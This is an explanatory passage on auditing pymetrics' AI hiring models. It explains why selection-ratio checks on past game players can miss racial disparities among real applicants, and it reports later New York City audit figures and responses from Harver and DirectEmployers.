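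The audit and the 2026 study can both be right because they tested the models on different people. The company checked each new model on past players who had reported their race and sex, not on the people who would later apply for the job. Suppose a model recommends 50% of Black and 52% of White past players, a ratio of 0.96. If White applicants then fit the profile more often than White past players did, the same model might recommend 66% of them and still 50% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.76.

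Checking for this would require testing each model again on its actual applicants. The company's documentation, as Wilson and colleagues quote it, called for separate tests for every combination of position and location and described annual checks on models already in use. The auditors did not examine those annual checks or whether the games measure anything relevant to job performance.

A later audit for New York City's law again used pooled data, as the city's rules allow for vendors. According to pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, Black applicants had the highest recommendation rate in 2024, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for White and 53.9% for Asian applicants. The models may have improved since 2022, or Black applicants may have applied more often to positions with higher recommendation rates. The pooled rates don't show which explanation is right, and ratios in individual positions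 could still be low.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the 2026 study. The company had supplied the data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block the findings. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, accepted that US employment law already requires analysis position by position and told its readers that employers remain accountable for hiring decisions made with AI.
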